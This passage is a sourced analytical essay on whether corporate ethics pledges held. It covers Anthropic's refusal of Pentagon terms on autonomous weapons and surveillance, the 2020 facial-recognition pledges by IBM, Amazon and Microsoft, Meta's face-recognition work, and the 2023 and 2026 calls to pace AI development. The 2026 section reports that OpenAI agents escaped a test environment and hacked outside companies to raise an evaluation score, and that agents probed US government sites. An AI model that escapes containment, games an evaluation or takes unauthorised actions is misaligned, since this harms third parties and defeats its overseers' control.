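The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best documented of these cases. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, using sworn declarations and emails from the negotiations. Many of the declarations came from Anthropic, but the government did not contest the main facts.

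American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public and could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and to carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

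Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction. It could not switch Claude off or see what military users asked it to do. The military version included a tool that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. It relied on its customer's assurances, much as Google did with Israel's Project Nimbus.

The limits also allowed much military work. The South Korean site iNews24 (2026), citing the BBC, reported that Claude sorted and analyzed information as part of Maven Smart System. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in the war that began on February 28. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, though Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive,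 Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike. If a human did approve each target, this use was consistent with the limit on autonomous weapons, but Anthropic could not check whether that happened.

#### The refusal

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

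Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways lawmakers had not foreseen, so surveillance could be legal and still do serious harm.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without limits. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that national security depended on it.

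Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defense. The formal designation followed on March 3.

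#### The case against supplier limits

The Pentagon mainly argued that Congress, the courts and the president determine what the armed forces may lawfully do, and that a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes some of that authority without having been elected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael also raised a practical concern, since an officer in the middle of an operation can hardly wait for a company's approval. He said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits.

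The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the limits themselves. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not Anthropic, makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Those offers weaken the charge of a veto, because a customer that can buy elsewhere is not under its supplier's control. The charge has more force when the product is already embedded in many systems, as Claude was, and takes months to replace.

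The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what the limits prohibited. A spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, the limits would have restricted the military little. But "mass surveillance" and "human involvement" have no fixed meaning, and the Pentagon wanted to define them itself. Anthropic wanted its own terms to apply where the law set no limits.

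In his four-page memorandum supporting the designation, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the model might contain hidden back doors. Anthropic answered that it could not access a model after delivery, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested every new version before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and later retreated from the sabotage claim. It argued instead that it could no longer trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

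#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
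| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | The government had appealed the March order | Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case |

The California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but ruled that the government had gone much further. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, which violated the First Amendment, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. It noted that on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote "we are very close here". Agencies later adopted Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Officials who really feared sabotage would probably have done neither.

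The appeals court majority, by contrast, held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, so the black-box argument can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept its rivals.

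Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, she read the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product. She also noted that the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

By November 20, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the appeals court's decision stands and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. The California ruling matters more for the rest of Anthropic's business because it rejected Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from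 dealing with the company at all.

#### What the refusal achieved

The evidence about Anthropic's own conduct is unusually strong. Emails and public statements from the time show that its chief executive rejected specific contract terms because of the two limits, after an explicit threat. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled contracts. That is the company's own estimate in a lawsuit, but it certainly lost the Pentagon's business. None of the other organizations in these cases is known to have taken a comparable loss to keep a promise about weapons.

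The promise was also narrow by then. Anthropic had already allowed Claude to be used for intelligence work and offensive cyber operations, and during the talks it gave up most of its remaining restrictions. The two limits it kept were the ones the Pentagon most wanted removed, and dropping them would have saved the contract, though a skeptic could say they were also the easiest to defend in public.

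It is much less clear that the refusal restrained the military. The Pentagon had planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August but took longer because Claude was built into so many systems. According to iNews24, the BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using them. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said staff on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic". Both men had reason to play down the loss, but the Pentagon did replace Anthropic's products. The new suppliers had accepted its demand to allow any lawful use, though OpenAI's contract seems to contain some protection against surveillance.

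Anthropic kept its rule, but the Pentagon took the work to companies with weaker ones. This is an example of Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends. Palantir had likewise taken over Project Maven when Google left in 2018. A supplier's refusal can stop a use of AI only if the customer has no adequate substitute or the other suppliers also refuse. Some employees of OpenAI and Google wanted their companies to refuse and filed a brief in support of Anthropic, in a personal capacity, but their employers signed with the Pentagon.

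In June 2026 a presidential memorandum barred companies from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on without the government's prior approval, Constantin reported. A company can still refuse to sign a contract, but once it has delivered such a model, it can't lawfully switch the model off without that approval, even if the military is using it for something the company's terms prohibit.

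## Limits on selling facial recognition, 2020 to 2026

Between June 8 and June 11, 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each promised to restrict facial recognition in response to the same protests, but on different terms. The results of these pledges are easier to compare than most, because companies usually make such pledges at different times and under different pressures. The comparison is still imperfect because the three companies had different amounts of police business to lose.

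Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares it with templates made from other pictures. Police use it mainly to identify suspects from photographs. By 2020 researchers had shown that some face-analysis products made more errors with women and people with darker skin. In a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amazon's product, Rekognition, wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence spread across the country.

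### Three promises in four days

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, made his announcement in a letter to Congress. The letter's main sentence, reproduced by the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center, is about a product and doesn't mention police. Krishna also wrote that IBM opposed using any company's facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Fortune, 2020). IBM later confirmed that it would stop research and development too, according to TechRadar's *IBM abandons all facial recognition work over potential for misuse*.

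Amazon announced its one-year halt in a two-paragraph post, which said it hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". The next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told an online conference that the company would not sell facial recognition to police until there was a national law (Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020)). In a written statement, Microsoft also promised stricter reviews of customers who wanted to use the technology "at scale" (CRN's *Microsoft Won't Sell Facial Recognition Tech To Police*).

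| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" | "one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" | "we will not sell this technology to police departments" |
| Who loses access | Every customer | Police | US police departments |
| What remains possible | Anything that is not "general purpose" | Use by groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children | Sales to other customers |
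| End | None stated | One year | A "strong national law grounded in human rights" |
| Outside check | None | None | None |

### IBM's British contract

IBM made the broadest promise, but its scope depended on the words "general purpose", which Krishna did not define in his announcement. In August 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported that IBM had won a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. IBM was to build a platform that would match fingerprints, and later faces, for police and immigration officials.

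IBM replied that the contract was consistent with its promise. It said the platform was not a general-purpose product and that officials would use it to identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs. The system could not take in video, which crowd surveillance normally requires.

IBM can reasonably argue that the contract fits the literal wording of the letter, because a system built for one ministry is not a product on general sale. But the platform compares one face with many stored faces, and in September 2020 IBM had told the US Commerce Department that this "one-to-many" matching was the kind most likely to lead to mass surveillance and racial profiling. The contract is also hard to reconcile with the halt in development, unless IBM was only assembling other companies' software. IBM's promise therefore partly changed its practice, since the company withdrew a product from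 the market but then accepted a large order for much the same function.

### Amazon's reading of its own halt

The June 10 post did not qualify the phrase "police use". The ACLU (2020), which had exposed Amazon's sales to police two years earlier, described the halt that evening as a moratorium on sales to "law enforcement". Amazon's terms of service soon allowed much more police use than that. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the terms and found no mention of the halt on June 24. From June 26, the terms applied the halt only to criminal investigations. The halt covers only the face comparison feature, and police may still use that feature to look for missing people.

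The narrower wording also made the halt harder to enforce. Amazon can usually tell which accounts belong to police departments, so it could enforce a ban on police use by checking its customer list. But to enforce a ban on use in criminal investigations, it has to know how officers use the service.

Congress had passed no law by May 2021, and Amazon extended the halt "until further notice", according to Inquirer's *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. Amazon gave no explanation, Courthouse News reported. The deadline obliged Amazon to decide publicly whether to resume sales to police while the issue was still sensitive, rather than allowing the halt to lapse quietly.

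#### The FBI project

The first serious question about Amazon's compliance came from a customer's records. Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, and in January 2024 reporters noticed a new entry in the Justice Department's inventory. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* described Tyr, an FBI project then in its "initiation" phase. The bureau was customizing Rekognition to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and videos. The entry did not mention facial recognition, though a face could count as identifying information.

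Amazon answered that its halt had always covered only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false". It added that many Rekognition features do not analyze faces.

Amazon could be right in two ways. The FBI may not use the face features, since Computer Weekly found that customers need separate permissions to detect objects and to detect faces. Or Amazon may not regard the FBI as a police department, in which case the halt would never have applied to it. Computer Weekly asked Amazon about both points, and a spokesperson repeated the general statement. The Justice Department did not say whether the FBI had access to facial recognition through the project.

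The inventory doesn't prove a breach, but it is useful evidence because the customer was legally required to publish it and neither party had announced the project. It also shows how much depended on a decision about scope that Amazon has never explained. Caitlin Seeley George of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told FedScoop that companies like Amazon "can decide the barriers of what their word means". The omission has become more important as the FBI has adopted more AI. According to FedScoop, the bureau listed 19 uses in 2024 and 50 in the department's 2025 inventory, some involving facial recognition.

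#### The Israeli military's photographs

In November 2026 The Guardian reported on another customer outside the halt, the Israeli military. Citing leaked documents and military sources, it found that the military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data center in early 2024 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*). The military used Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, to analyze the photographs during the war in Gaza (The Jerusalem Post, *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*). The documents do not show that Rekognition determined any particular arrest or detention, or what human review took place (Bureau of AI, *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*).

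This use did not break the 2020 pledge, which covered police but not armies. But according to Bureau of AI, the department that uploaded the pictures holds files on people in Gaza and the West Bank, including millions of photographs from their identity cards. Critics of police facial recognition had feared this kind of large-scale identification of civilians.

Amazon replied that it can't see what customers do with its services. That answer weakens the assurance it gave shareholders in its 2022 proxy statement that it would suspend or end access to Rekognition if it determined that a customer was violating its terms, which forbid illegal uses. Amazon will seldom be able to identify violations if it can't see how customers use its services. If the upload fell under Project Nimbus, the Israeli government contract that Amazon shares with Google, the leaked terms would also have barred Amazon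 from cutting off the military.

Amazon's halt probably changed practice partly. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that at least two police departments, in Florida and Oregon, had used Rekognition. No published document shows Amazon supplying face comparison to a police department for criminal investigations since the halt. But Amazon has never said how many departments were customers, so outsiders can't tell how much police work stopped.

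### Microsoft's later restrictions

When Microsoft made its promise, it was not supplying facial recognition to any US police department. Smith had said in 2019 that the company had turned down a California agency that wanted the technology in officers' cars and body cameras. The promise made this practice a public rule, but it did not clearly cover federal agencies. A week later, the ACLU published emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018.

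In June 2022 Microsoft went further than it had promised. It required new customers to apply for access to its facial recognition service and explain how they would use it, and gave existing customers a year to do the same. It also retired features that guessed a person's emotions, gender or age from a face, although it kept some of this technology for an app that describes the world to blind people. The retirement is easier to verify than a refusal to sell, because developers who relied on those features would notice when they stopped working.

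Microsoft's documentation now bars use of its facial recognition service "by or for" US police departments. The word "for" covers contractors, who under a simple ban on sales to police could still buy the service and pass the results to officers. TechCrunch reported that in May 2024 Microsoft added a similar rule to its terms for selling OpenAI's models. Microsoft also forbade police worldwide to use those models for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, in uncontrolled settings. Police outside the US could still use the models for facial recognition with fixed cameras.

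Congress has not passed the national law that would end Microsoft's promise. On September 25, 2026, five members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make some grants conditional on matching state bans, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). Under the bill, federal agencies would need explicit permission from Congress to use such systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Even if Congress passed a law, Microsoft would decide whether it was "strong" enough to end the promise.

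The promise has lasted partly because its condition is open-ended, so Microsoft has not had to renew it and would need a public reason to drop it. At first, the promise required nothing new. The rules of 2022 and 2024 changed what customers could do, but Microsoft presented the 2022 changes as part of a wider policy on responsible AI, so it is unclear how far those changes resulted from the promise.

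### How much business the companies gave up

Low revenue largely explains why the companies were willing to make these promises. A person familiar with IBM's decision told CNBC in 2020 that facial recognition had not brought the company significant revenue. Microsoft had no US police customers, and Amazon had few publicly known ones. None of the three published sales figures, but The Independent reported in 2021 that most police departments got the technology from lesser-known firms. The promises therefore did little to limit police use, even where the companies kept them.

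But low revenue doesn't explain the timing. By June 2020, Amazon had sold Rekognition for nearly four years (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). It kept selling to police after the ACLU exposed the sales in 2018, and it defended the product when researchers asked it to stop in 2019. Police sales were probably no larger in those years. The protests in June 2020 made the sales much more damaging to Amazon's reputation, and the company then had more to gain from promising to halt them than from continuing them. A critic quoted by Vanian called the halt a "public relations stunt", which may be a fair account of the motive, but the halt has now lasted more than six years.

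Revenue seems to have had more influence on what the promises left out. IBM accepted a £54.7 million order that the wording of its promise arguably allowed. Amazon's halt did not apply to the Israeli military and may not apply to the FBI, and Microsoft's promise didn't clearly exclude federal agencies. Google acted similarly when it stayed out of one large government cloud contract in 2018 but bid for another in 2021 under the same principles.

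### Meta's deletion and its smart glasses

Meta used facial recognition on Facebook users and did not sell it to police. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut down the system, which recognized people in photos and videos, and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned the feature on. Meta cited public concern and unclear regulation for the decision. It also had a financial reason, since it had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law that lets people sue companies for collecting their face data without consent.

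Deleting data seems a stronger commitment than a sales rule, which a company can reverse by editing a web page, but Meta could still make new face templates because it kept the recognition software and left the photographs on Facebook. Doing so would carry the same legal risk as before. Meta told The New York Times that it had not ruled out using the technology in future products. In October 2024 it began testing facial recognition again, to detect advertisements that misused celebrities' faces and to help people recover hacked accounts. It said it would delete the face data after each comparison.

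Meta's plans for smart glasses go much further. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was working on a feature, known internally as Name Tag, that would let wearers identify people they looked at. An internal memo from 2025 suggested launching it when the advocacy groups likely to object would be busy with other concerns. The memo is stronger evidence of Meta's intentions than the company's public statements because it was an internal document.

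In June 2026, WIRED found code for the unreleased facial recognition feature in the Meta AI app, which people use with Meta's smart glasses (Campbell (2026), in *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*). According to Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, Meta had added core components as early as January but said it was still only exploring the technology. The app was on 50 million phones, and Meta had said the software "does not exist" (Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

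The most detailed evidence comes from a security researcher who took the app apart. *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026) reports that the researcher found three face models, a database and a search index on the phone. The researcher fed in a test photo by calling the app's code directly, and the software found the face, converted it into a template of 2,048 numbers and searched the index. When it found a match, the phone displayed "Person Recognized".

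Buchodi noted that the feature did not appear on an ordinary account, that a screen the message should have opened was missing, and that Meta did not send any identities to the phone during the test. The findings show that Meta had done more than discuss facial recognition, but they are not evidence that it was identifying strangers.

Meta had removed the code by June 8, four days after the news broke (Miller, 2026, *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*). In *VICTORY*, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credited the public outcry for the removal. Meta could put the code back in a later update. In September, two parents and their children, in Illinois and California, sued the company over the unreleased software (The A.V. Club, *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*). The next month,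 Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta that its camera glasses were "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" and gave it until November 25 to reply (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

Amazon and Microsoft still had their sales rules after more than five years, while Meta was testing facial recognition again within three years of its announcement. After little more than four years, Meta had added it to the glasses app in dormant form. Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses* contrasted this with the company's public retreat on Facebook. But Meta had not broken a promise, because it had never ruled out new products. Its deletion covered data it already held, whereas Amazon and Microsoft had made commitments about future customers.

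Meta also had more to gain by returning to facial recognition, which could become a selling point for its glasses, while police sales were a small part of Amazon's and Microsoft's business. Because only Meta deleted its data, there is no way to separate the effect of deletion from that of the financial incentive.

Deleting the old face templates protected Meta's users in a way a sales rule could not have, because the company could no longer use the templates and no one could steal them. The deletion did not stop Meta's work on facial recognition for its glasses. Meta removed the code for that work from its app only after outsiders found it, which they could do because the app ran on phones they owned. Outside researchers cannot check Amazon's Rekognition in the same way because it runs on the company's servers.

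## Calls to pause or slow AI development in 2023 and 2026

The facial recognition pledges seem to have cost IBM, Amazon and Microsoft little revenue. A company that slows its AI development, however, delays what may become its most valuable product while rivals continue developing theirs. Leaders of AI companies still publicly supported a slowdown in 2023 and again in 2026, though they mostly asked governments or the whole industry to act. Such a request, like Singer and Söll's 1973 letter, is a call rather than a pledge unless the signers also limit their own work.

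### The six-month pause of 2023

In an open letter published on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the important developers, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed the letter, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in techyes' *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*.

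The threshold was hard to apply because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it. The signers also did not say what they would do if other laboratories refused to pause.

Few of the signatories could have stopped a leading laboratory's training. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, did sign. In April 2023 Stability AI released StableLM, a set of language models far smaller than GPT-4.

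Musk had incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada on March 9, thirteen days before the date on the letter. In April, Business Insider reported that he had bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. He announced xAI in July and said he would pause advanced AI if he could but did not think a pause was realistic. The company's first model, Grok, appeared in early November, about six weeks after the letter's six-month period ended. It performed worse than GPT-4 in xAI's own tests.

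So neither man clearly violated the pause the letter asked for. But a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while xAI hired staff and bought chips. Musk therefore gave up little by signing, and he would have gained if others had complied. This doesn't establish why he signed, since he had warned about AI for years.

The letter is not known to have stopped any training run. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting the signers rather than joining them. Amodei (2026) later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling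 stronger ones.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, to score higher on an evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of several AI companies published the next large appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

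The 2026 signers wanted the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by SmarterX. Automated development means that AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the request was weaker than the one in 2023 because the signers wanted the means to slow down in case that became necessary. No company had to change its plans to comply.

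OpenAI endorsed the letter, but in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". By then the company had already interrupted some of its own training because of the Hugging Face attack. The letter can't have caused that interruption, because the attack came first.

Employees are among the few people who can notice when a company's conduct departs from such a statement. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 OpenAI employees among the signers and credit Wang with coining the term "pacing". All three worked on safety at OpenAI, which fired them later that year. They write that the way OpenAI handled the firings has made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right, OpenAI has weakened one of the few checks on its own promises.

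### The proposals of September and November

On September 12 Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation. His second was that the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

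His plan had three steps. Each frontier AI developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The commitment added an outside check, which most of the pledges on weapons and facial recognition lacked, but it did not oblige the company to slow down.

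Support came the same day. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced, and Demis Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but left the details open (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of the three announced a delay in those messages. Altman did say that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

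In a second essay on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to admit embedded evaluators and assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run. After finishing a significantly stronger model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Companies could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability without matching gains in safety. Amodei still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

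OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, that day. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. But the proposal also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In a commentary of the same title, the education researcher Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little unfair, because the proposal would make progress conditional on safeguards, though the limits could keep moving upward.

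### What the companies did

| Company | Public support for slowing down | Development and releases around that time | Delay or limit it adopted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei signed in July and wrote the two essays | Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 | Later start for its next training run, a pause in new frontier releases and a 14-day wait |
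| OpenAI | Company endorsement in July, Altman's agreement in September, joint proposal in November | Record rate of experiments in August; frequent model updates | Pauses in some training in the summer and again in September |
| Google | Hassabis's endorsement in September; support for a global pact in November | Gemini updates throughout the year | None known |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Musk's endorsement in September | Grok in use on the Pentagon's Maven platform by September | None known |

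#### Anthropic

Anthropic did more than it had promised in September. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees from capability teams to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and limited internal use of one model pending more tests.

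These are the company's claims about its own plans, and nobody outside it has published the original training schedule. They still deserve some weight. Six days before the essay appeared, a spokesperson told Mills (2026) about a delay, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Anthropic had also become a listed company that autumn, so false statements about its next product could expose it to legal claims from investors. The embedded evaluators, who Amodei says have begun work, may eventually be able to confirm the delay.

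Six weeks is short in absolute terms, but Amodei describes it as a considerable sacrifice in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Smaller research projects continued, however, and Amodei expects them to recover part of the lost time. Anthropic also paused releases only after putting four new models on sale in three months, and it did not withdraw any of them.

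Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait at least four times as long. Parekh reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could end them without breaking its word.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI stopped training sooner than Anthropic, in response to failures of its own. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed its temporary slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, lasted two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the largest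 planned runs were still on hold, while smaller training continued. The Rundown AI found that the largest run was still on hold on August 26.

OpenAI seems to have held back one dangerous kind of work but not its research as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported in September that in mid-August the company ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. OpenAI disclosed the figure itself, although it was awkward for a company asking for a slower pace. More experiments do not necessarily mean faster progress, and some may have concerned safety.

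The second pause came in late September, within hours of OpenAI disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It gave no date and named no outsider who would judge the safeguards. Altman's endorsement of pacing less than two weeks earlier may have made it harder to continue training, but the incident is the more obvious cause of the pause.

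#### Google and SpaceXAI

Neither Google nor SpaceXAI seems to have announced any delay after the September endorsements. No internal documents, testimony or staffing records have become public that show whether the endorsements affected decisions at either company. Hassabis and Musk may have changed plans privately, but there is no available evidence that they did.

The evidence about computing investment is poor for all four companies. None of them seems to have published how much computing power it used to make models more capable before and after its statement. Those figures would be the most direct way to detect a slowdown.

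### Why a company might ask for a rule it does not follow alone

Suppose two companies think AI development is too fast. If both slow down, they gain time for safety work and keep their relative positions. If only one does, the other may take its customers and staff. Each may therefore keep going whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would prefer to slow down together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI companies in July.

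A company can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone and still race its competitors until the rule exists, because without it, companies that continue gain an advantage over those that stop. The scientists who signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA could more easily stop before there was a rule, because the experiments they gave up were not their employers' main source of income.

A company that does not want to slow down can also ask the government for a rule, especially if it expects the government to refuse, so what the company gives up while it waits is better evidence of its intentions than the request. In September President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". VandeHei and Allen reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law and the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House.

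#### The charge of hypocrisy

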